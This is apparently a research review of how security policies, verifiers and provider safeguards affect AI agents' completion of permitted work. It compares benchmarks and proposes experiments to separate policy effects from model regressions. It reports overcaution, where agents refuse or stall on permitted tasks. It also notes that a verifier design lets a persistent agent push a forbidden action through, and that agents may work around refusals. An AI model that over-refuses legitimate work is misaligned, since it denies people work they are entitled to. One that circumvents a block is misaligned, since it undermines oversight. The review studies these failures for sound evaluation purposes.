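Extra work lowers the completion rate only when it pushes a run past its limit. Suppose a task has a 60-minute limit, and four unrestricted runs would take 20, 35, 45 and 55 minutes. If a blocked download adds 20 minutes to each, the last two no longer finish in time. The completion rate drops from 100% to 50%, even though all four runs would have reached a correct result with more time. With a two-hour limit, all four would pass, but at a higher cost.

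On the 32 affected tasks, the same agent's successful runs on the same task took 36% longer with the policy than without it. At that rate, any run that would normally use more than about 74% of its time limit would run out of time. The true slowdown is probably larger, because the comparison leaves out runs that failed because of the detour.

Persistence can be expensive even when it works. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest passes, but its total cost on all 89 tasks rose by 167%. The published totals imply that 60% of the increase went on the seven foreclosed tasks, where its spending rose from about $1 to $48 for each run through all seven. On the 82 possible tasks, its cost rose by 68%. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost as few passes on those 82 tasks while its cost rose by 24%, so an agent can adapt well without spending that much more.

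### The Verifier Tax study

Sah and colleagues studied what happens when a verifier blocks an action and the agent has to revise it. They used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model ran in three setups: as a plain agent, with an added planner and verifier, and with a verifier that also had explicit policy rules. The same model played every role. They ran each task three times per model and setup, for a total of 2,970 runs.

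The table compares the plain agent with the setup that had explicit rules. The last column gives the pass rate after what the paper calls policy rejections.

| Model and domain | Passes, plain agent | Passes, with verifier | Token use | Passes after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.8 times | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 2.6 times | 17.4% |
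| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 2.2 times | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.0 times | 6.1% |

Sah and colleagues call the added computation a "verifier tax" and report that recovery ranged from 21% on simpler tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks. They conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find a permitted alternative.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The near-zero figure comes from a separate category of safety rejections, and for GPT-OSS-20B in retail it is based on three runs, all of which failed. After policy rejections, agents passed 6% to 17% of retail runs. More importantly, agents passed almost as often after a rejection as they did overall. They failed at least 70% of tasks even without a verifier, so we can't infer much about recovery from a low pass rate after a rejection.

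The paper's recovery rate also counts every pass, including those in which the agent broke a rule. GPT-OSS-20B had a safe success rate of 0.0% on airline tasks with the verifier, so according to the paper's audit, the agent broke a rule in every run that "recovered" there.

In retail, a mismatch between the verifier and the audit may explain much of the low safe success rate. The most common violation was using invented customer details, and the paper's example is an agent that looks up a made-up "John Doe". But the verifier's instructions told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it wouldn't block such a lookup and the agent would have no chance to recover.

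Most of the increase in token use came from adding the planner and verifier, so it also doesn't measure the tokens used for recovery. Both components add model calls to ordinary turns, even when the verifier rejects nothing. Token use had already risen by 2.2 to 2.7 times in the setup without explicit policy rules, and adding the rules changed it little.

If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the system carries out the third anyway, so the agent could get a forbidden action through by persisting. This rule barely affected the results. Sah and colleagues rescored the runs as if the third rejection had ended them. Only 28 runs had reached that point, and one of them had passed.

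The use of small models is a more serious limitation. In Boundary-Bench, whose agents are much stronger, runs on the 32 affected tasks passed 46.7% of the time when the policy blocked at least one action and 66.2% of the time when it blocked none. The tasks are too different from τ-bench's for a direct comparison, and the policy may block more actions on harder tasks. Still, nearly half of the runs with a blocked action succeeded, so very low recovery isn't typical of agents in general.

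### Following the rules without doing the work

An agent may also avoid every forbidden action but leave the permitted work undone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested how often this happens in customer relationship management (CRM), the office work of keeping customer records and handling requests. Banerjee, Lan and Cao work at Salesforce, which sells CRM software. Each of the benchmark's 555 tasks has a list of requirements, which may cover the actions taken, their order, the final records and the reply to the customer. A run passes only if it meets all the requirements for its task.

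The requirements for 165 tasks include at least one prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must not change. Sixteen systems attempted each of these tasks once, for a total of 2,640 runs.

| Result on tasks with a prohibition | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Broke no prohibition but failed another check | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

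Of the 876 failed runs, 644 (73.5%) broke no prohibition. Across the whole benchmark, the most common fault in every system was that the agent's actions did not match those the task required. Tightening the rules further would not address the cause of these failures.

The result doesn't show that the prohibitions caused the failures. The systems passed 82.1% of runs on tasks without prohibitions, but those are different tasks, and Banerjee and colleagues never ran the same task with and without its rules. They also point out that a forbidden action may be absent because the agent did too little to reach it. In some of the 644 runs, the agent may therefore have kept to the rules only because it failed early.

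### Whether poor adaptation is a loss of capability

People disagree about how to describe an agent that completes less permitted work after the rules tighten. On one view, the model is unchanged and the rules cause the loss by making the permitted route longer, so fewer runs reach the end. On the other view, adapting to rules is itself a capability, and an agent that does it badly is a worse agent for any organisation that has rules.

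Sah and colleagues describe the extra computation as a "robustness premium", which suggests that the added robustness justifies it, but they blame the failures on the agent's limited reasoning. Davidovich and colleagues lean towards the same explanation and call for agents that adapt better to policies.

Two agents with almost the same unrestricted score, run on the same version of the same harness, provide the best evidence for treating adaptation as a separate capability. On the 82 possible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 72.8% of runs without a policy and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 72.4%. Under the strictest policy, Opus 4.8 passed 68.7% and Sonnet 5 only 58.9%. If the policy made every task harder by a fixed amount, two equally good agents should have lost about the same. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the gap under the strictest policy is roughly 1 to 18 points. The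 true gap may be smaller than the one observed, because this pair stands out among 12 agents.

How well an agent adapts depends on its harness as well as its model. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its usual harness, Grok Build, and 13.9 points in Codex. A team that sees a large loss could try another harness before looking for another model.

None of this makes the loss a regression, but the same rules can lower completion more for one agent than for another. The two views also suggest different remedies, which a team can test by giving the agent more time, clearer refusals or advance notice of the rules.

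### More time

If the agent can find the permitted route but works too slowly, a longer time limit should restore the lost passes. In Boundary-Bench, extra timeouts account for 4.4 points of the 7.4-point fall. If more time had turned all of them into passes, the fall would have been about 3 points. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test longer limits, and some of the timed-out runs would probably have ended in wrong answers even with more time.

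Buchanan and colleagues did lengthen the time limits on the same family of tasks, though without a security policy. At the default limits, more than half of the failed runs were timeouts. More time closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so the apparent difference in skill was largely due to speed. Tight limits can have an even larger effect. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), the executability score of Java test code written by three coding agents rose from 10.5% with a 60-second limit to 92.4% with a ten-minute limit.

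Sah and colleagues found little benefit from longer conversations. In a separate retail experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, the pass rate was 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with 30, and it rose no further with 80. They infer that the model was limited by its reasoning rather than by time. However, the same model had passed about 21% of retail runs with 15 turns in the main study. They attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but that seems too small to explain such a large gap, so this experiment is weak evidence either way.

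The longer limit has to apply with and without the policy, because unrestricted agents also time out. Scoring only the tasks the agent finished in time is not a substitute for the longer limit. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.7% of the tasks that every setting finished within its limit, but there were only seven such tasks, and it cautions that they may be easier than the ones that timed out.

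### Clearer refusals

An agent may also fail because a refusal gives it no guidance on what to do next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested this on τ²-bench with a gate and five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In another, it also learned which rule the call had violated and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

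| Model size (parameters) | No gate | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2 billion | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4 billion | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9 billion | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27 billion | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Overall, the hints restored about half of the 3.8 points lost with bare refusals. Four models did better with them and the largest did worse. Each model ran each task only once per condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The agents recovered from 48 refused actions, up from 34.

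Sankar and colleagues also tested how often a small correction would have made a refused call acceptable. They took 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call and had a program search for a single edit, to a nearby value, that would satisfy both the policy and the user's intent. It found one in 88 cases. The other refusals may also have had a permitted route, since the program tried only a limited set of edits.

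*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a larger effect on 70 cases chosen because they trigger refusals. After a first refusal, the agent completed the user's task in 50.0% of cases when the gate returned the condition that had failed, 32.5% when it returned a generic refusal, and 34.9% when it returned no message. The test used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

An error message may be most useful when it names the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five models on several kinds of tool failure. When the agent lacked a permission and the message gave only the cause, the agent stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of runs. Agents recovered in 28% of runs when the message said "Please re-authorize to continue", and in 53% when it named the login tool. For mistakes in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit, the wording made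 almost no difference. Logging in is easier than finding another route around a policy, so these gains may not fully carry over to policy blocks.

### A stated policy in place of a silent one

Agents in Boundary-Bench have to infer the limits from error messages that don't explain them. A company would normally tell a new programmer where to get software, and an agent given the same information might go straight to a permitted source. If stating the policy restored most of the lost passes, that would mean the agents had failed more from lack of information than from lack of skill. Davidovich and colleagues didn't compare results with and without a stated policy.

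Evidence from other settings suggests that agents use such information. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a system blocks calls that break a procedure and tells the agent why. The models repeated a call after a warning in at most about 4% of cases. Boundary-Bench's agents returned to blocked destinations far more often, although automatic retries inflate that figure. The warnings still led one model to make about six extra tool calls per run and another about ten.

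The best way to convey a limit depends on the agent. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer, so the right response was to abstain. For three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a refusal from the tool raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 32.3%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction raised abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%, while the tool's refusal raised it only to 3.2%. The study tested whether agents stop, not whether they find another route, but it gives a team reason to try both methods before concluding that its agent can't adapt.

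## Changes in the model, its prompt or its serving

Telling an agent about its policy usually means adding text to its prompt, so the agent is no longer frozen. The new text may distract the model or make it overcautious, but it may also teach it how to do the task. A new model version or a provider's safety classifier can also change the score, sometimes without the team noticing.

### Policy text that teaches the task

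*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy system of CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. Some policies can block a request or hold an action until a person approves it. Others only add advice to the prompt or the tool descriptions. The researchers ran the agent with zero, two and five policies on 26 questions about recruitment data, three times each. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate rose from 46.2% to 71.8% and then to 78.2%.

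The paper's appendix describes all five policies as advice that cannot block a call, so tighter governance may not have raised the score, even though it appears to have. The results for each task show where the 25 extra passes came from.

| Policy | What it tells the agent | Extra passes (78 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the tools | Decline questions that no tool can answer | 15 |
| Tool warnings | Avoid 19 unreliable tools and prefer 13 others | 4, two of them shared with the first policy |
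| Several tools | Query specific tools instead of one summary tool | 3 |
| Averages | Divide the total by the number of job openings | 3 |
| Missing ID numbers | Ask for an ID only if it would help | None of its own |

The paper's main text attributes the first policy to an "Intent Guard", which ends a run before the agent acts. The appendix lists it as a "Playbook", a set of instructions in the prompt. The policy's 15 passes came from five questions that the agent should decline. Without the policy, the agent asked for an irrelevant ID or called unrelated tools.

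These improvements are real, but a team could have achieved them through better documentation, without forbidding anything. The appendix matches each policy to the failures it fixed, so Shlomov and colleagues probably wrote the policies after seeing the agent fail these tasks. The gain may be smaller on new tasks.

Company policies often mix advice with prohibitions, and gains from the advice can hide losses from the prohibitions. If the advice adds 20 passes and a badly worded prohibition removes 12, the total still rises by eight.

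Even one piece of advice can greatly affect task completion. *FIRE* (2026) tested a policy about keeping services running on seven command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. With the policy, passes rose from 7 to 19 of 21 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 11 to 19 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither model did worse on any task, but seven tasks are too few to rule out chance.

But the advice has to be good. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), rules written by people raised two small models' success rate in text games from 15.6% to 20.6%, but rules a system derived from records of earlier runs brought no clear gain over a fixed baseline.

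### Policy text that gets in the way

Most research on long prompts measures how many rules a model follows, not how many tasks it finishes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time. With seven constraints, the strongest model met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

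Part of that decline is multiplication. A model that meets each of seven constraints 90% of the time, independently, will meet all seven only 48% of the time. But rules can also interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), models wrote Python code under style rules, including a limit on line length. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to that limit 99% of the time when it was the only rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 went from 97% to 2%. Both models are old, but the example shows that a model can fail to apply a rule it follows easily when that is the only rule.

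Agents' prompts are often longer than these. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of agent prompts, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models generally did worse as either number grew. The decline can also be sudden. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with 10 to 500 keyword rules, in which the strongest models' performance held steady and then dropped sharply past a certain number of rules. A team might therefore add rules for months without a visible decline and then see a large one after a small addition.

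Missing a rule lowers the rate of compliant completions, but not necessarily the completion rate. The completion rate falls if the agent neglects the task itself or withholds permitted work, and there is less evidence on how often that happens. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) studied the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. The agents followed the instructions, but the files didn't generally raise task success, and they increased cost by over 20% on average. The extra work behind that increase could cause failures under a tight time limit.

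Overcaution varies a lot between models. *LPS-Bench* (2026) ran four open models on 56 harmless tasks with and without a prompt that stressed safety. Some models did moderately less useful work with the prompt, but there was no uniform fall. GPT-4o's fall to one approved request in 24 in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests was an extreme case.

Results on τ-bench may understate the problem for companies with long manuals. According to *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), the benchmark's policy documents typically specify only one or two workflows each.

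A team can tell distraction from overcaution by looking at how the runs fail. A distracted agent skips steps or gets them wrong, while an overcautious one stops or asks for approval it already has. Another easy test is to repeat the policy at the end of the prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of work on long instructions, reports that this often brings joint compliance back to 90–100%. If repetition helps, the model could follow the rules but had lost track of them.

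### Refusals, cut-off runs and silent switches

A model's safety training and its provider's classifiers can affect a run in several ways.

| Event | What the agent's harness receives | Effect on the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An ordinary reply that declines the request | The run usually ends and counts as a failure |
| Cut-off | A broken connection | A failure, unless the harness reconnects and finishes |
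| Silent switch | An ordinary reply from another model | The other model's work counts towards the named model's score |

In Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues recorded refusals or cut-offs in 98 of the 9,612 runs, on five of the 12 agents. OpenAI's servers interrupted 43 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex harness reconnected and finished 25 of them, and 23 of those passed. Anthropic's models returned a refusal in the other 55 runs, and all of those runs ended there.

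Without a security policy, such events led to failure in at most six of any agent's 267 runs, so they lowered no agent's score by more than 2.2 percentage points. They didn't become more common as the policy tightened, affecting 28 runs at the lowest level, 41 at the middle one and 29 at the strictest. They therefore can't explain much of the 7- to 18-point falls in the scores.

The increase at the middle level came mostly from Claude Opus 5, which had 8, 20 and 11 affected runs across the three levels. Twelve of the 20 were on the seven foreclosed tasks, where the agent has to try operations that the policy blocks. These numbers are small, but they suggest that blocked actions could trigger a classifier in some set-ups. Otherwise the task's subject mattered most. All 98 runs came from 16 tasks, and a security task called vulnerable-secret had the most, with 18.

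The 2.2 points don't include the effect of silent switches, which were far more common. Opus 4.8 received 29.9% of Claude Fable 5's requests, spread unevenly across runs. About 72% of Fable 5's runs used only Fable 5, 13% used only Opus 4.8, and 15% used both. Switching didn't always prevent a refusal. On a protein-design task, Opus 4.8 took over and then refused the same request.

The share of switched requests can be much higher on other benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so readers could learn little about Fable 5 itself from an ordinary score there. The fallback rules can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic notes in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that, after publishing the first version, it changed one group of safeguards, which now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. A team that wants a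 frozen agent should therefore log which model answered each request, as Davidovich and colleagues did.

### Telling refusal from inability

A low completion rate can mean that an agent refused tasks or that it was unable to complete them. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases on 250 harmful web tasks, such as posting misinformation on a forum, by sorting each run into one of four levels. Human annotators applied the scheme to 150 of the tasks for two models.

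| What the agent did | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Started, then refused | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Tried and failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Completed the task | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Both models left most of the harmful tasks undone, for different reasons. Claude refused nearly two-thirds of them, while Qwen tried almost everything and usually failed. A more skilled version of Qwen might complete many more of these tasks. An evaluator also has to read the whole run, because most of Claude's refusals came after it had started work (second row), and a program that checked only the first reply would have missed them.

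Tur and colleagues also pair each harmful task with a safe one that has similar wording and needs similar skills. An agent might have to send a shop owner a threat in one task and a thank-you note in the other. If it completes only the safe one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation. They turn this into a score:

**normalised safety score = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed ÷ safe tasks completed)**

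The score still rises when an agent fails a harmful task by accident, so it works best alongside the refusal count. Claude scored 55.0% and Qwen 21.5%.

Refusing was correct on these harmful tasks. To explain lost ordinary work, a team has to make the same count on permitted tasks, where an agent can mention safety but fail for a reason other than refusal. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts a failure as an over-refusal only if the run's record shows that the agent mistook a permitted action for an unsafe or unauthorised one. It counts all other failures on permitted tasks as ordinary failures.

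Refusals are easier to count if the agent has an explicit action for refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added such an action, along with a separate safety-reasoning step, to agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90%, and the agents still completed 93% (GPT-4o) and 99% (GPT-5) of harmless tasks.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A developer can also run the same model with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic's system card comes close to this by reporting scores for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, says the card attributes the gap to Fable 5's fallback rather than a difference in capability. R&D World (2026) lists the scores.

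| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary programming and computer use. On Terminal-Bench, which includes security tasks, they lowered the score by 3.7 points. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on that benchmark involved a fallback. If the safeguards didn't affect the other runs, they lowered the average score of the fallback runs by about 18 points.

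That is more than the overall difference in skill would predict, because Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. The classifier may flag tasks that Opus 4.8 is unusually weak at or also refuses, or switching models mid-run may hurt performance. Part of the gap may also be due to chance.

Most teams can't repeat this test because they can't switch off a provider's safeguards. They can't simply use Anthropic's published fallback rate of 20.9% either, because Davidovich and colleagues found a fallback in 27.6% of runs on the same benchmark.

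### A regression under fixed rules

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports an apparent regression from July 2026. Toloka sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies follow one of the article's main recommendations, which is not to rely on public benchmarks alone. But the article describes its method in detail and offers its results for download.

Toloka compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 711 office tasks in six fields: airlines, fast food, logistics, manufacturing, travel and a bank's personnel department. Every model attempted every task five times at each of two reasoning settings, under the same policies, tools and grader. A run passed only if the final database matched the expected one exactly. Toloka averaged the five runs of each task, compared the models task by task, and gave the six fields equal weight.

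| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% (−3.7 points) | 57.0% (−8.7 points) |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% (−4.0 points) | 59.5% (−6.7 points) |

All four 95% intervals exclude zero. The interval for Sol at the medium setting, for example, runs from −5.7 to −1.8. Newer versions normally do better on these tasks. Toloka checked 11 other upgrades within model families, and all raised the score.

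At the medium setting, the fall was largest on tasks that other models usually solve, while Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the hardest fifth of tasks. To see what went wrong, Toloka had a Claude Sonnet model review the 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 passed at least four of five runs and its successor passed at most one. The model reviewed all the cases twice, so the counts are given as ranges.

| What went wrong | Cases |
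|---|---|
| Surplus action, such as a duplicate ticket | 39–43 |
| Wrong value written | 30–31 |
| Policy found but misapplied | 23–28 |
| Required step left out | 16–17 |
| Ambiguous task | 4 |
| Information not found | 3–4 |

Surplus actions and wrong values make up between 56% and 60% of these cases by Toloka's counts, though Toloka describes the share as about two-thirds. In one such case, the agent correctly worked out that a $35 fee was non-refundable and that the traveller was due $662, but then refunded $697.

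If the airline team had switched to Terra on the day it tightened its rules, the switch alone could have produced a fall as large as the eight points it saw. The kind of failure would help the team judge which change was responsible. A stricter gate tends to leave work undone, so duplicate tickets and wrong refunds, which are changes the agent made, would suggest the model switch. But an agent might also create a duplicate while trying to get around a refusal, so the team would still have to read the runs.

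Exact grading affects the size of the measured regression, because one superfluous ticket fails an otherwise correct run. Extra records account for about 2.3 of the 3.7 points that Sol lost at the medium setting, but only 2.2 of Terra's 8.7. A company that doesn't mind duplicates would see a much smaller fall for Sol, but still a clear one for Terra. Toloka found five possible faults in its grading, but leaving out the affected tasks changed no result by more than 0.2 points.

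The main caveat, which Toloka states, is that it ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July. Something in OpenAI's serving may have changed in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says each new model came with safeguards adapted to it. Safeguards that only refuse requests or cut off runs would mostly leave work unfinished, so they are an unlikely cause of duplicate tickets and wrong refunds. A silent switch to another model could cause such errors. In either case, the agent that customers received did worse on these tasks, but the evidence can't show that the model's weights caused the decline.

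Toloka acknowledges other limits. Six fields are too few to show that the fall would appear in other kinds of work. The simulated user is a language model that reacts to the agent, so the conversations weren't identical. The reviewer knew which model had produced each run and whether it had passed.

Toloka's explanation has some outside support, but it is weak. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, tested the models on τ²-bench's telephone-service tasks. Toloka reports that GPT-5.5 scored 93.9%, Terra 86.3% and Sol 85.1%. Those tasks also depend on the final state, which fits the explanation. But the scores come from each model's best published setting rather than matched settings, and Sol beat GPT-5.5 on the other seven public benchmarks in Toloka's list. To settle the question, a separate team would have to run both models on the same tasks at the same time.

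## Experiments that tell enforcement from regression

If the airline team switches models in the same week as it adds its two rules, it can't tell from the before and after scores which change lowered completion. To find out, it also has to run the old model under the new policy and the new model under the old policy.

### Four scores instead of two

Suppose the team runs all four combinations on its 100 tasks and gets these completion rates.

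| | Old policy | New policy | Loss from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| New agent | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
| Loss from the agent | 4 points | 7 points | |

The score fell by 15 points, from 70% to 55%. The new policy costs the old agent 8 points, and under the old policy the new agent scores 4 points less than the old one. That leaves 3 points, which appear only when the new agent works under the new policy:

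**15 = 8 (policy) + 4 (agent) + 3 (combination)**

The 4 points are the regression, because the rules were the same for both agents. The 3 points mean that the new agent copes worse with the new policy. It might propose more forbidden actions, give up sooner after a refusal, or work more slowly and run out of time on detours. It could have any of these weaknesses without scoring lower under the old policy.

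Neither change alone caused the 3 points, so the team shouldn't assign them to either. To decide what to change, it can compare two of the four scores directly. If the policy is staying and the question is whether to go back to the old agent, the relevant gap is 7 points (62% versus 55%). If the agent is staying and the question is whether to relax the policy, the gap is 11 points (66% versus 55%).

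Davidovich and colleagues published enough results to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of a change of harness. Grok 4.5 passed 82.0% of runs in Grok Build without a policy and 62.9% in Codex under the strictest policy. Of the 19.1-point difference, the policy accounts for 7.1 points, the harness for 5.2, and the interaction between the two for 6.8.

The combined part can also arise from measuring losses in points when pass rates without a policy differ. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points to the strictest policy in Codex and 9.0 in Grok Build, but the policy removed about a quarter of its passes in both harnesses. The point loss was smaller in Grok Build because Luna passed less than half as many runs there without a policy. A team should therefore compare the share of passes lost as well as the points. In the invented example, the policy removes 11% of the old agent's passes and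 17% of the new agent's, so the new agent loses more on both measures.

Completion can rise overall even when a new gate lowers it, if the model changes at the same time. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, a gate with hints raised the score of the 2-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points and lowered that of the 27-billion-parameter model by 6.5. A team that moved from the small model to the large one while installing the gate would have seen completion rise by 2.9 points. The team would not have known from this rise that the large model scored 9.4 points higher than the small one when neither had the gate, and 1.5 points lower when both did. Each task was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

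The team should score all four combinations with the same grader and run them over the same days, in random order. Toloka's comparison of GPT-5.5 with its successors did not establish whether OpenAI's serving had changed between the two sets of runs. In *FIRE*, the same model with the same policies and tasks passed 20 of 28 runs in one experiment and 17 of 28 in another. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the team has only its old records and can't rule out such differences.

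*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) avoids the model's randomness by replacing the model with a fixed program that plans without knowing the policy. Enforcement is then the only difference between runs, and it added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. This isolates the gate's mechanical overhead, but it is a poor guide to how a model would recover from a refusal, because the program reacts only as its programmer decided it should.

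### Tasks the policy should not touch

Most policies restrict only some tasks. If completion also falls on the others, something else is probably wrong. In Boundary-Bench, the strictest policy lowered success by 15.8 points (70.3% to 54.5%) on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, but by only 2.0 points (73.8% to 71.8%) on the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked.

The groups started within four points of each other, so harder tasks alone don't explain the larger fall. A general problem, such as a week of poor service from the model's provider, would probably have lowered both groups' scores. Subtracting the unaffected group's change from the affected group's gives an estimated policy effect of 13.8 points on the affected tasks.

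That estimate may be slightly low, because the policy can still restrict the agent on an "unaffected" task if the agent takes a different route from the benchmark's solution. Among runs with complete logs, 14.4% of those on unaffected tasks hit at least one limit, compared with 51.6% of those on affected tasks.

An unaffected group is especially useful when the old agent is no longer available. If the new agent does much worse than the old agent's recorded results on tasks that the policy doesn't affect, the likely cause is the agent or its serving. The airline team may have trouble finding enough of these tasks, because its confirmation rule applies to every booking change. The team would have to use requests that the old policy already forbade and questions about flights, or write new tasks.

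Yu and colleagues divided their airline tasks differently, by whether the gate had refused anything. They report, without giving figures, that completion did not fall on tasks with no refusals, and they infer that the gate caused no overblocking there. But overblocking can occur only on tasks where the gate refused something, so this result is no evidence about how common overblocking is.

A label that depends on what the agent did also distorts the comparison. Suppose 100 equally hard tasks each have a 70% chance of success, and a gate flags forbidden calls without blocking them. Agents tend to propose forbidden calls when a run is going badly, so the gate flags calls in 15 of the 30 failed runs but only 5 of the 70 successful ones.

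| Tasks, sorted after the gated runs | Passes without the gate | Passes with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 where the gate flagged a call | 14 (70%) | 5 (25%) |
| 80 where it flagged nothing | 56 (70%) | 65 (81%) |

The gate had no effect on any run, yet it appears to sharply lower completion on the tasks it flagged and raise it on the tasks it didn't. That false improvement could hide a real loss of several points in the unflagged group. Yu and colleagues ran each task five times, which should reduce the distortion but doesn't remove it.

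Refusal records also miss limits that an agent foresees and never tests. In Boundary-Bench, about a third of the runs had incomplete logs, and these runs were not a random sample. The published figures imply that runs on unaffected tasks passed about 77% of the time when their logs were complete, compared with 71.8% for all runs under that policy.

The team can avoid these problems by assigning labels before any run. The labels can come from replaying reference solutions, comparing the new rules with the answer key, or reading the wording of the task, which is the method in *FIRE*. Some will be wrong, but the errors won't depend on how a particular run went, so they will mostly make the two groups look more alike than they are.

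### Gates that only log

A log-only gate, like the one in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, records its decisions but lets every call run. A team can compare runs with no gate, a log-only gate and an enforcing gate to separate the effect of having a gate in the loop from the effect of its refusals.

The first of these effects can matter because checking takes time. Yu and colleagues' airline runs averaged 20.1 seconds without a gate, 21.3 seconds with their gate, and 37.1 seconds when a language model checked each change instead. Under a tight time limit, the slower check could cause failures without refusing anything. Comparing the no-gate and log-only conditions would reveal such failures.

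A log-only gate also lists the calls that the enforcing gate would have refused. A team can get a similar list by replaying the rules over old recordings, but the log-only gate's list comes from the current agent. Since a log-only gate lets forbidden calls through, it belongs in a test environment.

A gate that blocks nothing can still appear to lower task completion. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports 20 retail runs from τ-bench with a gate and 20 without, using GPT-4o at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. The gate approved all 20 changes the agent submitted, yet eight of the 20 results differed between the conditions. Five favoured the runs without the gate and three favoured the runs with it, so completion was 10 points lower with the gate. The paper attributes the differences to randomness in the model and the simulated customer, which is the most likely explanation.

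Before testing a new policy, a team should run its existing setup twice and compare the scores. If the two scores differ by eight points, an eight-point fall under the new policy is weak evidence that the policy had any effect.

### Sham policies

Adding the new rules to the prompt also makes it longer and changes its layout. A sham policy has the same length and format as the real one but gives no relevant guidance. The difference in task completion between no policy and the sham shows the effect of the extra text, and the difference between the sham and the real policy shows the effect of the rules.

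*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used this design to test planning advice rather than rules, with four models on 23 retail tasks. Real advice raised success by 7.2 points compared with a shuffled version (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The shuffled version scored 1.9 points higher than a minimal prompt (interval −3.5 to +7.1). The extra text did no measurable harm, although the test could have missed a loss of about three points.

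A good sham policy is hard to write. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies a model that plays the user of a companion chatbot. The model's prompt lists personal facts and the conditions for revealing each one. The placebo prompt shuffles which fact goes with which condition, so its length doesn't change, and only about one fact in ten keeps its true condition. Shuffling a policy's rules in this way would be risky. If the airline team attached its confirmation rule to the wrong tool, the agent might obey the false rule and fail some tasks. A safer sham would contain rules about something absent from the tasks, such as hotel bookings.

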